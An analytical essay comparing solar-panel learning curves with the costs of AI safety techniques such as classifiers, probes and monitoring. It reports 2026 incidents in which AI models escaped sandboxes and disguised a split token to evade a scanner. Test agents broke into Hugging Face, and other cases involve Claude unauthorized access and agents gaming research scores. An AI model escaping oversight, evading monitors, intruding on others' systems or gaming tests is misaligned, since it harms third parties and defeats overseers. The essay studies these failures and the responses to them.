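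The rule for the next dollar can favour deployment too early in a technology's development, because experience curves describe products that already work well enough to sell. In 1976, doubling the 4 megawatts of solar panels installed worldwide would have cost about $330 million, and the curve predicts a 20% fall in cost for that doubling. The same reasoning would support government purchases of the first version of almost any product, however poor. Practice can make a known design cheaper, but if the cells degrade within weeks, producing more of them won't necessarily reveal a better material.

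Fischer and Newell's formula gives the best learning subsidy for sales of a technology that already works. The subsidy, as a fraction of the future cost per unit, is $(1-r)\,a\,D$ times the ratio of future yearly output to cumulative output. In their baseline, that ratio is about a tenth and the subsidy is 4% of the cost. If future yearly output will equal cumulative output so far, the same formula gives about 40%. Learning subsidies are therefore most valuable for a technology that has sold little and will sell a lot.

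Solar panels in the early 2000s fit that description, since the industry shipped 706 gigawatts in 2025, many times its total output before 2005. But a government has to set the subsidy before it knows future sales, and a subsidy based on Nemet's projections from that time would have been too low.

The case for subsidizing panel makers' learning is now weak. If a subsidy of 5 cents a watt were enough to sell an extra panel, $1 billion would add 20 gigawatts, which is ten days of shipments and 0.6% of all the panels shipped by the end of 2025. Even with $a$ at 0.32, that would lower cost by only 0.2%. Spending the $1 billion on research would lower cost by the same amount if the research exponent were 0.1 and the knowledge stock were $50 billion. Large manufacturers also now pay for their own research, so public money probably achieves more when spent on designs they neglect. The choice between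 research and deployment therefore again concerns technologies that nobody sells yet.

A technology may need a full-sized plant to prove that it works before it can move from the laboratory to the market. Nemet (2023), in *Public support for low-carbon demonstrations*, calls this gap the "valley of death". Private companies have weak incentives to build such a plant, because rivals can learn from it, the capital cost is large, the technology may fail and demand is uncertain. Neither a research grant nor a subsidy per watt sold covers these costs well. Direct government funding for the plant also has risks, since companies know more about their projects than officials do, cautious agencies avoid the projects most in need of help, and lobbyists push for their clients.

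## Which solar cost drivers have counterparts in AI safety techniques

The rule for the next dollar starts from a cost per watt. To apply it to AI safety, a funder first has to know what a safety technique costs and which parts of that cost can fall. Kavlak and colleagues added up what it took to make a solar cell and divided the total by the usable watts it produced. The equation below follows the same pattern for a safety technique that handles requests to an AI system. It is a construction for this comparison, not a published model:

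$$S = \frac{1}{h}\left[\frac{D}{N} + kp + R + wV\right]$$

Here $D$ is the cost of developing the technique, $N$ is the number of requests it serves before something replaces it, $k$ is the compute per check, and $p$ is the price per unit of compute. $R$ is the cost of human review per request, $w$ is the share of requests the technique wrongly refuses, and $V$ is the cost of each wrong refusal. The bracket is the cost per request. It is divided by $h$, the share of harm the technique prevents, just as the cost of a solar cell is divided by its efficiency.

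Techniques differ in where their costs fall. In preference training, a developer trains a model to give answers that human or AI judges prefer. Nearly all of the cost is in $D$, because the finished model needs no separate check. An output classifier is a second model that reads requests or answers and stops harmful ones, so it uses compute on every request. Interpretability tools examine a model's internal workings, and running costs have been published for one of them, the probe.

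| Term in the safety equation | Solar counterpart | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Price of compute ($p$) | Price of polysilicon | Close |
| Compute per check ($k$) | Silicon consumed | Close |
| Development cost per request ($D/N$) | Plant size | Partial |
| Human review ($R$) | Factory labour | Partial |
| Wrongful refusals ($wV$) | Yield | Partial |
| Harm prevented ($h$) | Cell efficiency | Absent |

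Wafer area and the cost of glass, silver and other materials have no obvious counterpart in AI safety techniques. They accounted for about a third of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012.

### The price of compute

Until the 2000s, solar firms bought silicon that chip makers had made cheap. Safety techniques are in a similar position because they run on the same chips as ordinary AI services, which use far more compute.

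AI companies usually charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a test. Among the models that gave the best scores for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The tests covered science, mathematics and software engineering, though the software estimate is based on few models.

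They also split this fall into causes. Anyone can run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. Dividing the price trend for these models by the fall in hardware prices left a gain of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. That leaves a factor of roughly 1.7 to 3.3 a year for cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins.

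In the safety equation, the part of the fall in token prices that comes from better algorithms belongs in $k$, because a better algorithm does the same check with fewer calculations. Only the rest belongs in $p$. Counting the whole fall under $p$ and then counting better algorithms again under $k$ would repeat Nemet's double counting of silicon and efficiency.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower fall. Using 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale built from 4,605 test scores, Zhu estimates that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The equivalent range in *The Price of Progress* is 80% to 90%, but that study covers an earlier period and follows only the best-value models, while Zhu includes every model on sale that had both a price and test scores. Even so,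 the lowest prices among the more capable models in Zhu's data fell by only 37% to 57% a year. For a still earlier period, April 2023 to March 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold.

Zhu also found that the price of any given model fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all of the gain came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price, and half of it came in two months, February and September 2025. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu's data don't establish that the price of a completed task fell.

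This makes cheaper compute harder to use than cheaper polysilicon. A solar firm could put cheaper polysilicon into the same panel, but an AI developer gets most of the saving from cheaper compute only by rebuilding a safety classifier on a newer model, then training and testing it again, which adds to $D$.

Cheaper compute also leaves the safety overhead unchanged as a percentage. If checking an answer takes 25% as much compute as generating it, halving the price of compute halves both costs. The overhead in dollars can rise, however. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models became larger and did more reasoning before answering. A monitor that must be as capable as the model it checks will follow that rising price, while one that only needs to match last year's performance will get cheaper.

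### Compute per check

The clearest equivalent of thinner wafers in AI safety is the reduction in compute needed for Anthropic's classifiers, which are meant to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic, the version it described in 2025 raised compute costs by 23.7%, and its 2026 successor adds roughly 1%. The paper on the successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), says the overhead and refusal rate "limited the deployment viability" of the first version.

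*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, explains how Anthropic's researchers calculated the overhead. They sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude's ordinary traffic, counted the tokens that the main model and the classifiers would process, and priced both at the company's public rates. The overhead is therefore a ratio of prices, and the ratio of actual compute would be different if Anthropic earned a different profit margin on small models than on large ones.

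Most of the later saving came from reusing calculations the main model had already done. As a model processes a request, it produces lists of numbers, called activations, at each token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score for how harmful the request looks. That takes one short calculation per token, whereas a separate classifier has to process the whole request again.

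*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares several designs. The details of the largest model are confidential, so the figures marked with an asterisk are illustrative.

| Type of check | Compute, as a share of the main model's |
|---|---|
| Separate classifier, four sizes | 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% |
| Copy of the main model's last layer, retrained to detect harm | 4.25%* |
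| Probe, after adding a question about harm to the request | 3% |
| Probe that keeps a running average over the request | 0.1%* |

The retrained layer detected harmful requests about as well as a separate classifier that used 25% as much compute as the main model. The running-average probe performed between the classifiers that used 2% and 9%, with at most a twentieth of the compute.

A developer can save more by using two checks in sequence, with a cheap one that reads everything and an expensive one that reads only what the cheap one flags. The average cost is

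$$k = k_1 + f\,k_2$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the costs of the cheap and expensive checks and $f$ is the share of harmless requests that the cheap check passes on. With a 0.1% probe, a 25% classifier and 5% of requests passed on, the total is 1.35% of the main model's compute, compared with 25% for running the classifier on everything.

Anthropic's 2026 system works this way. Its researchers first replaced two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, with a single classifier that reads both together. This worked better but used 50% more compute. They then put a probe in front of it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a fortyfold reduction in compute, but the baseline is the single-classifier design, which used more compute than the 2025 system. Compared with the 2025 system, the reduction is about 24-fold, from 23.7% to 1%.

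Google DeepMind's experience is similar. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They note that using a model as capable as the one it guards to check every exchange could double the cost of the service. They also tested a probe that passed only uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller commercial model. This combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Because the probe itself costs almost nothing, that implies about 2% of requests went to Flash.

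Compute per check is therefore a close counterpart to silicon use, and it fell much faster than silicon use ever did. But once a check adds only 1% to compute, further research on $k$ can save at most that 1%.

Anthropic's two figures are also far from enough to draw an experience curve, and none of the studies compared here includes one. The 2026 figure is an estimate for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, while the first system guarded an earlier model. A classifier that costs 25% as much to run as one model would cost only 5% as much as a model five times as expensive, so changing the main model can make the classifier appear to have improved. Calculating a learning rate would also require the number of requests the classifiers had handled by each date, which Anthropic does not give alongside the costs.

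### Dividing up progress in AI training

The closest AI counterpart to the solar decompositions is research on language model training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved every eight or nine months since 2012, a 22,000-fold reduction by 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which innovations had produced it.

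An innovation that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. A series of ablation experiments changed or removed parts of a small model, one at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same score. Most components gave a gain of less than 2. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from the change of basic design, gives 21.7, but the gain from all of them together was only 7.9. The innovations' effects partly overlap, so their separate gains overstate the combined gain, just as the estimates for single solar inventions added up to more than the total.

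They then trained models of increasing size to see whether any gain depended on scale. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to 2023 training budgets gives a 352-fold gain.

| Innovation | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total, on a logarithmic scale |
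|---|---|---|
| Change from LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Innovations that help about equally at any scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The changes in the top two rows, which make up 88% of the total, help more in larger training runs. A small developer can therefore gain far less than a large one from the same algorithms. This resembles solar after 2001, when larger factories accounted for much of the saving.

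The total is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 it was meant to explain. It also relies on extrapolating far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had about 29 million parameters and was trained with a tiny fraction of the compute used for leading models in 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling between the two designs by 25% in each direction, the scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain, but the size of the total is much less certain.

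The study measures capability per unit of training compute and doesn't cover safety. Gundlach and colleagues note that their measure leaves out progress such as constitutional AI, a form of preference training in which an AI judges answers by written principles. They also cover no innovations after 2023. The results still bear on safety costs in one way, because classifiers are language models too. Anything that makes a model of a given ability cheaper to train also makes a classifier cheaper to develop, even if safety wasn't the goal.

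Measured efficiency gains also depend on the choice of baseline. A series of ever larger modern models seems to gain about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but shows no gain when compared with an ordinary Transformer. The 40-fold and 24-fold figures for Anthropic's classifiers also differ because they use different baselines, so a reader who sees only one of them can't tell how much cheaper safety has become.

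### Development cost and human review

A widely used safety technique spreads its development cost over more requests, much as a larger solar factory spreads its overheads over more panels, but the cost per unit falls faster for the safety technique. Doubling the number of requests, $N$, halves the development cost per request, $D/N$, whereas doubling a plant's output cuts the size-dependent costs per panel by 17% in Kavlak and colleagues' equation. If a classifier costs $1 million to develop, its development cost is $1 a request over a million requests and 0.1 cents a request over a billion.

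The match is only partial because a solar factory can keep running for years, while a new model can make a safety technique obsolete. A probe reads the activations of one model, so a developer has to train a new probe for each model. A large company with many users recovers that cost quickly, but a small one may not recover it before the next model arrives.

Some of the development costs are public. Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers with one pass over about 70,000 prompts. Claude models wrote all the prompts from a written description of what to allow and forbid, which avoided paying people to write them. Kramár and colleagues found that training probes on very long inputs would cost more than ten times as much for similar results. They instead designed probes that learn from short inputs and still work on long ones, and used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests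 programs, to search for better designs.

Testing takes more labour. Anthropic reports that people spent over 1,700 hours trying to get past its 2026 system. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is about $170,000, or less than 0.02 cents a request when spread over a billion requests. This estimate excludes the researchers' own time, which may well be the larger cost.

Preference training should depend even more on $D$. If a developer needs 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers and a person takes three minutes over each, the work takes 5,000 hours. An AI judge would replace those hours with compute, moving the cost from a term that rises with wages to one that falls as compute gets cheaper. The studies compared here give no figures for either kind of labelling, or for how much compute preference training takes relative to pre-training (the first and longest stage, which uses large amounts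 of text), so we can't tell from them how much of the cost AI judges remove.

Human review during use is the closest counterpart to factory labour, which the solar equation includes among the costs that fall as plants get larger. The cost of review per request doesn't fall with volume. If one request in 10,000 goes to a reviewer who costs $2 a case, review adds 0.02 cents a request, whether the company handles a million requests or a billion. That cost falls only if the automatic checks flag fewer cases or the reviewers work faster.

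AI could also do part of the reviewing. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models cost about 3% of what a person would charge for tasks of the length at which the models succeed half the time. If a person had to redo the failed half, the total would be about 53% of the human cost. Finding the failures would also take labour, and for safety decisions that might be most of the job.

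### Wrongful refusals and yield

A factory that breaks a cell loses the money it spent on the cell, whereas a classifier that blocks a harmless request wastes some compute and also denies the user an answer, which may be worth much more. The 2025 version of Anthropic's classifiers added refusals of harmless requests equal to 0.38% of traffic. The 2026 version refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

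Suppose an answer takes 1 cent of compute and a wrongful refusal costs the user 50 cents in lost time. The published rates then give the following costs per request:

| Version | Extra compute | Wrongful refusals | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.237 cents | 0.190 cents | 0.427 cents |
| 2026 | 0.010 cents | 0.025 cents | 0.035 cents |

Refusals' share of these two costs rises from 44% to 71% because compute costs fall faster. In this example, a company that wanted to reduce its safety overhead further would gain more from better accuracy than from faster checks.

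Solar yields rose over the decades, but wrongful refusals have not fallen as steadily. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which passed requests that its classifiers flagged to a less capable model, so users still got an answer, but a worse one. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the company had expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded it on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The first rate is a share of sessions and the second a share of test tasks, so they don't contradict each other, and neither can be compared with the 0.05% rate, which is a share of harmless requests.

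The rate then both rose and fell. Anthropic introduced a stricter cybersecurity classifier and acknowledged that it would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. In August, a retuned biology classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model in the company's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

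Another difference is that a solar manufacturer bears the full cost of its broken cells, so it has every reason to reduce them, while AI companies pass part of the cost of wrongful refusals on to their users. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* sets out the company's billing rules as of September 2026. When a classifier blocks a request before the model has produced any output, Anthropic still charges for it in three categories, where it says its false positive rates are lowest: biology, the development of leading AI models, and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. It doesn't charge for such blocks in cybersecurity, the fourth category listed. If a classifier blocks an answer partway through, the user pays for the text produced so far. A replacement answer from the weaker model is charged separately, at that model's rates.

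The company still loses money if customers leave. The founder of a firm that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. The risk of losing customers gives a developer some reason to improve, but a weaker one than a manufacturer has, and its strength depends on how easily customers can switch.

### Harm prevented has no fixed unit

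Manufacturers rate solar panels in standard sunlight, so the wattage of a 1980 panel can be compared directly with that of a 2025 panel. AI safety has no equivalent test for $h$, the share of harm prevented.

Anthropic's first classifiers reduced the success rate of a set of attempts to misuse Claude from 86% to 4.4%, which puts $h$ at about 95%. The company's researchers later tested the same classifiers in new ways and found attempts that succeeded more often. The best estimate of $h$ therefore fell even though the classifiers hadn't changed, whereas looking for light that a solar panel can't convert doesn't reduce the panel's efficiency.

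The harm at stake also depends on the main model. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 biology safeguards similar to its predecessor's, but gave Opus 5.5 stricter ones because it was more capable in biology. A more capable model can therefore need a technique with more overhead, including more wrongful refusals, to keep the remaining harm at the same level. A record of safety overhead over time would mix this effect with any improvement in the technique.

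A developer can also raise $h$ without improving its classifier, by lowering the score above which it blocks a request. This stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Solar manufacturers have no comparable setting that trades yield for efficiency. Kramár and colleagues chose their probe's threshold by minimizing a weighted sum of the two errors, with the heaviest weight on harmless requests that the probe flagged. Another company could use the same probe with different weights and publish a different $h$ and $w$.

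Some techniques produce both fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than others on the same test. Cunningham and colleagues' running-average probe used the same compute as a simpler probe that averaged over the whole request, but the simpler probe did worse than even their smallest classifier. This is the closest parallel to making a more efficient solar cell at the same cost, though it holds only for their test requests.

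Dividing by $h$ is also questionable. Raising $h$ from 95% to 99% lowers the cost in the equation by only 4%, although it removes four fifths of the remaining harm. If that harm could be catastrophic, the equation greatly understates the gain. Safety techniques also don't add up the way solar panels do. Two identical panels produce twice the power of one, but two techniques that each prevent half of the harm together prevent three quarters if their failures are independent, and only half if they always miss the same cases.

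A developer could get closer to a fixed unit by testing every new technique on the same requests, with the same main model and the same rate of wrongful refusals. But fixed tests become less reliable when models see the questions in training. Zhu found signs of this in six of the nine capability tests that could be checked for changes across generations of models. Removing the six barely changed the ranking of the models, but in one version of the calculation it reduced the estimated yearly fall in prices from about 53% to 30%. A fixed test of harm prevention would have the same problem, and people trying to misuse the model would keep changing their methods after the test was written.

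## What deployment and research have each done for AI safety

Harm prevented has no fixed unit, so nobody can fit an experience curve to a safety technique to estimate its learning rate. The evidence on what deployment and research have contributed comes from a few well-documented cases. Most are failures at AI companies during 2026, and one is an experiment in which AI agents did safety research.

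### The argument for learning from use

OpenAI follows what it calls iterative deployment, releasing gradually more capable systems and using what it learns from each to make the next one safer. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* compares two ways AI might progress. If highly capable AI arrives in a single jump, today's systems are useful mainly as practice, and caution means holding them back, as OpenAI initially did with its language model GPT-2. If ability grows in small steps, the current system is the best guide to the next, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI has argued that society needs time to adjust to each step. Sales of AI systems can also pay for fixes, much as growing panel sales paid for manufacturers' research.

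The argument works only if failures appear while still small, somebody notices them, and the next system is similar enough for the lesson to apply. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the statement inclines the company to release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). For a new kind of failure, that evidence may not exist until the failure has happened.

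### A model that OpenAI withdrew and restored

The best example in the argument's favour comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026). OpenAI had given a limited number of its staff access to a model trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one kept looking for a way round. In one test, it was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's own instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, and submitted the results on GitHub.

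In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access token. The model cut the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them when the program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. OpenAI's existing controls mostly checked one action at a time, and each of these steps could look harmless by itself.

OpenAI withdrew the model, built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions. It also added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. This evidence is limited because OpenAI gave no counts and rated the severity itself, and because a model may act differently when a session is replayed. Still, a short period of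 use exposed failures that OpenAI's tests had missed before it gave staff access.

This took very little use. Learning-by-doing in a solar factory takes thousands of repetitions, but OpenAI learned from a few new kinds of failure that its staff were watching for. Another thousand instances of the split token would have taught it little more. If that is typical, the variety of conditions a technique has faced and how closely it was monitored are probably better measures of experience than the number of requests it has handled.

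### The attack on Hugging Face

On the same day, OpenAI's security staff found evidence that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An unreleased research model did much of the damage, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

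The agents had no direct internet access and could install software only through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted. They exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, where they found exposed Hugging Face credentials. Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR, which tests AI systems, worked at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate the attack. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

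There had been two months of warnings. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–26 | Left notes for one another in Artifactory, then used a flaw in it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed some of the activity |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to Artifactory during an ExploitGym run | Staff investigated an alert, but advised that the run did not have to stop |
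| July 4–7 | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Staff found the break-in, took that copy offline, blocked the flaw and restarted cyber tests |
| July 8–13 | Found another flaw, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face | Detected suspicious activity on July 19 |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the same report that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and that the leaders handling incidents had not understood the significance of the message board. The information had come from failures in operation, but no one with the authority to stop the tests had put it together.

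The agents were also learning from these events. OpenAI had trained the research model while the flaws in Artifactory were open, and training rewards a model for finishing a task even by a route nobody intended. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more frequent as training went on. More experience therefore made this model more dangerous, which would correspond to an exponent on use with the wrong sign in the two-factor curve.

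#### What OpenAI learned and changed

OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to tasks that may be impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. A shorter or better-checked test would have given them less reason to look for a way out.

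Since the attack, OpenAI has cut most of its research systems off from the internet and moved risky code into stronger sandboxes. It has also extended the automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It estimates that the current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. A system designed after an incident should be good at catching that incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how the monitoring would handle a different one.

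Few of these safeguards were new. OpenAI writes that many of its methods for aligning models were in development well before July, and it already protected customers with some of the other safeguards. One of these is "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI replayed sessions and found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in them. When OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software that customers get with Codex, its coding tool, attempts to compromise outside systems fell to less than 1% of their usual rate.

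This somewhat supports the deployment argument, because OpenAI had built these protections for its products but left them out of its research tests. It doesn't show that public release was safe, since the attack arose in internal testing and no customer was using the research model. The incident mainly led OpenAI to apply existing methods more widely.

#### What it cost Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents reached. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace its credentials and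 reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events.

The safeguards on commercial AI models made that work harder because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. In the safety equation, refusing to help an investigator is a wrongful refusal, and its cost is far above the 50 cents assumed earlier for an ordinary user.

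OpenAI learned a good deal from the attack, but another company, Hugging Face, bore much of the harm. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, though its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The security writer Bruce Schneier asked why OpenAI wasn't facing charges under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A developer that doesn't pay for the harm its tests cause will run more tests and take fewer precautions.

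### What one company's failure taught another

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to review its own test transcripts for similar problems. The review began two days later and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar. The office also argued that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

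This spillover resembles those among Californian solar installers, and it happened quickly. One company's public failure led a rival to find failures it already had the data to find. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release "did not warn us" that the problem was so severe.

The three cases happened in an outside tester's environment, where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company relied on one layer of defence where it needed several. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to state in the prompt what the model must not do and to confirm that every task is solvable. OpenAI's unsolved tasks show why the solvability check matters.

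Anthropic then ran an experiment to test whether the cause was training on tasks that reward cheating, which it suspected makes a model more willing to do harm. Its researchers trained a large model on 80 real training environments in which cheating had occurred or was possible. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several released Claude models behaved as badly.

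The comparison changes little besides the training, so it is much better evidence of cause than a reconstruction of the Hugging Face attack, where flawed tasks, long reasoning and messages between agents were all present. But another AI system simulated the results of every action, so the model never acted on a real network, and Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating in training is the only cause of such incidents.

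Anthropic had been working on the problem before July. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after signs of cheating, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including cheating and broken tasks. But human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer.

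### An experiment in automated safety research

Researchers can look for failures without exposing the public to them, and they can compare several fixes on the same model. This is usually slow because people have to propose and test each method. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work. Two of the three researchers are at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

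They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public tests already measure:

- sycophancy, or giving way to a user's false belief
- complying with harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards
- obeying instructions hidden in documents or tool results
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- exploiting a flawed measure of success
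- hiding uncertainty

For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five others searched for a fix for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could read one another's findings before trying again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

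The score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closes:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A model that rises from 60% to 90% has closed 75% of its gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps gives 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give 57%. They also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

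The agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Their top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures on another test they had never seen. The gains also held when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience, to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to write up an idea, which Chen and colleagues then carried out. For all seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

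Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. One of Anthropic's charts makes the gap look even larger by comparing 85% for the agents on deception with 20% for people. The 85% is the average of the agents' final results over several runs, while the 20% is the average of six human proposals. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal for deception at 20%.

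An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. This comparison excludes about 75 hours of processor time for 150 attempts, and the labour of building and checking the tests.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. But the agents still had human help. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique, and on power seeking, 95% used preference training. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing the shared forum cut it from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the sizes of these effects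 are uncertain, but they suggest that the agents benefited from earlier research by others and from each other's results.

#### Where the method stops working

The agents could improve only what a test could score, and somebody had to know about a failure before writing a test for it. OpenAI's tests before internal use had not checked whether a model would split a token to fool a scanner. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on tasks people can't easily judge may contain serious errors that neither people nor agents detect, leaving a company falsely confident that its model is safe.

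Some agents also cheated. The monitor caught 39 cases among 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4%. In most of them, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but in ten, an agent built training data that imitated a test. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that others might.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours it found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic describes this as about 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. That overstates the gain, because the normal procedure has to cover far more than ten failures. The agent was also trying to improve its score on the same audit that produced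 the 65% figure, so the figure probably makes the method look better than it is. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains in their study would last through long training on other tasks.

### Where today's techniques began

Sorting safety techniques by origin takes the same kind of judgment as assigning wafer size to research or to practice. On the evidence of these cases, a rough version looks like this:

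| Technique | Where it mainly began | What the other side added |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Research | Failures in use show what to train against |
| Output classifiers | Research | Use exposed the compute cost and wrongful refusals |
| Probes | Research | Commercial services needed probes that work on very long inputs |
| Monitoring of whole sessions | Internal use | Replayed sessions allowed a controlled test |
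| Screening of training tasks | Training of commercial models | An experiment showed the harm that flawed tasks can do |

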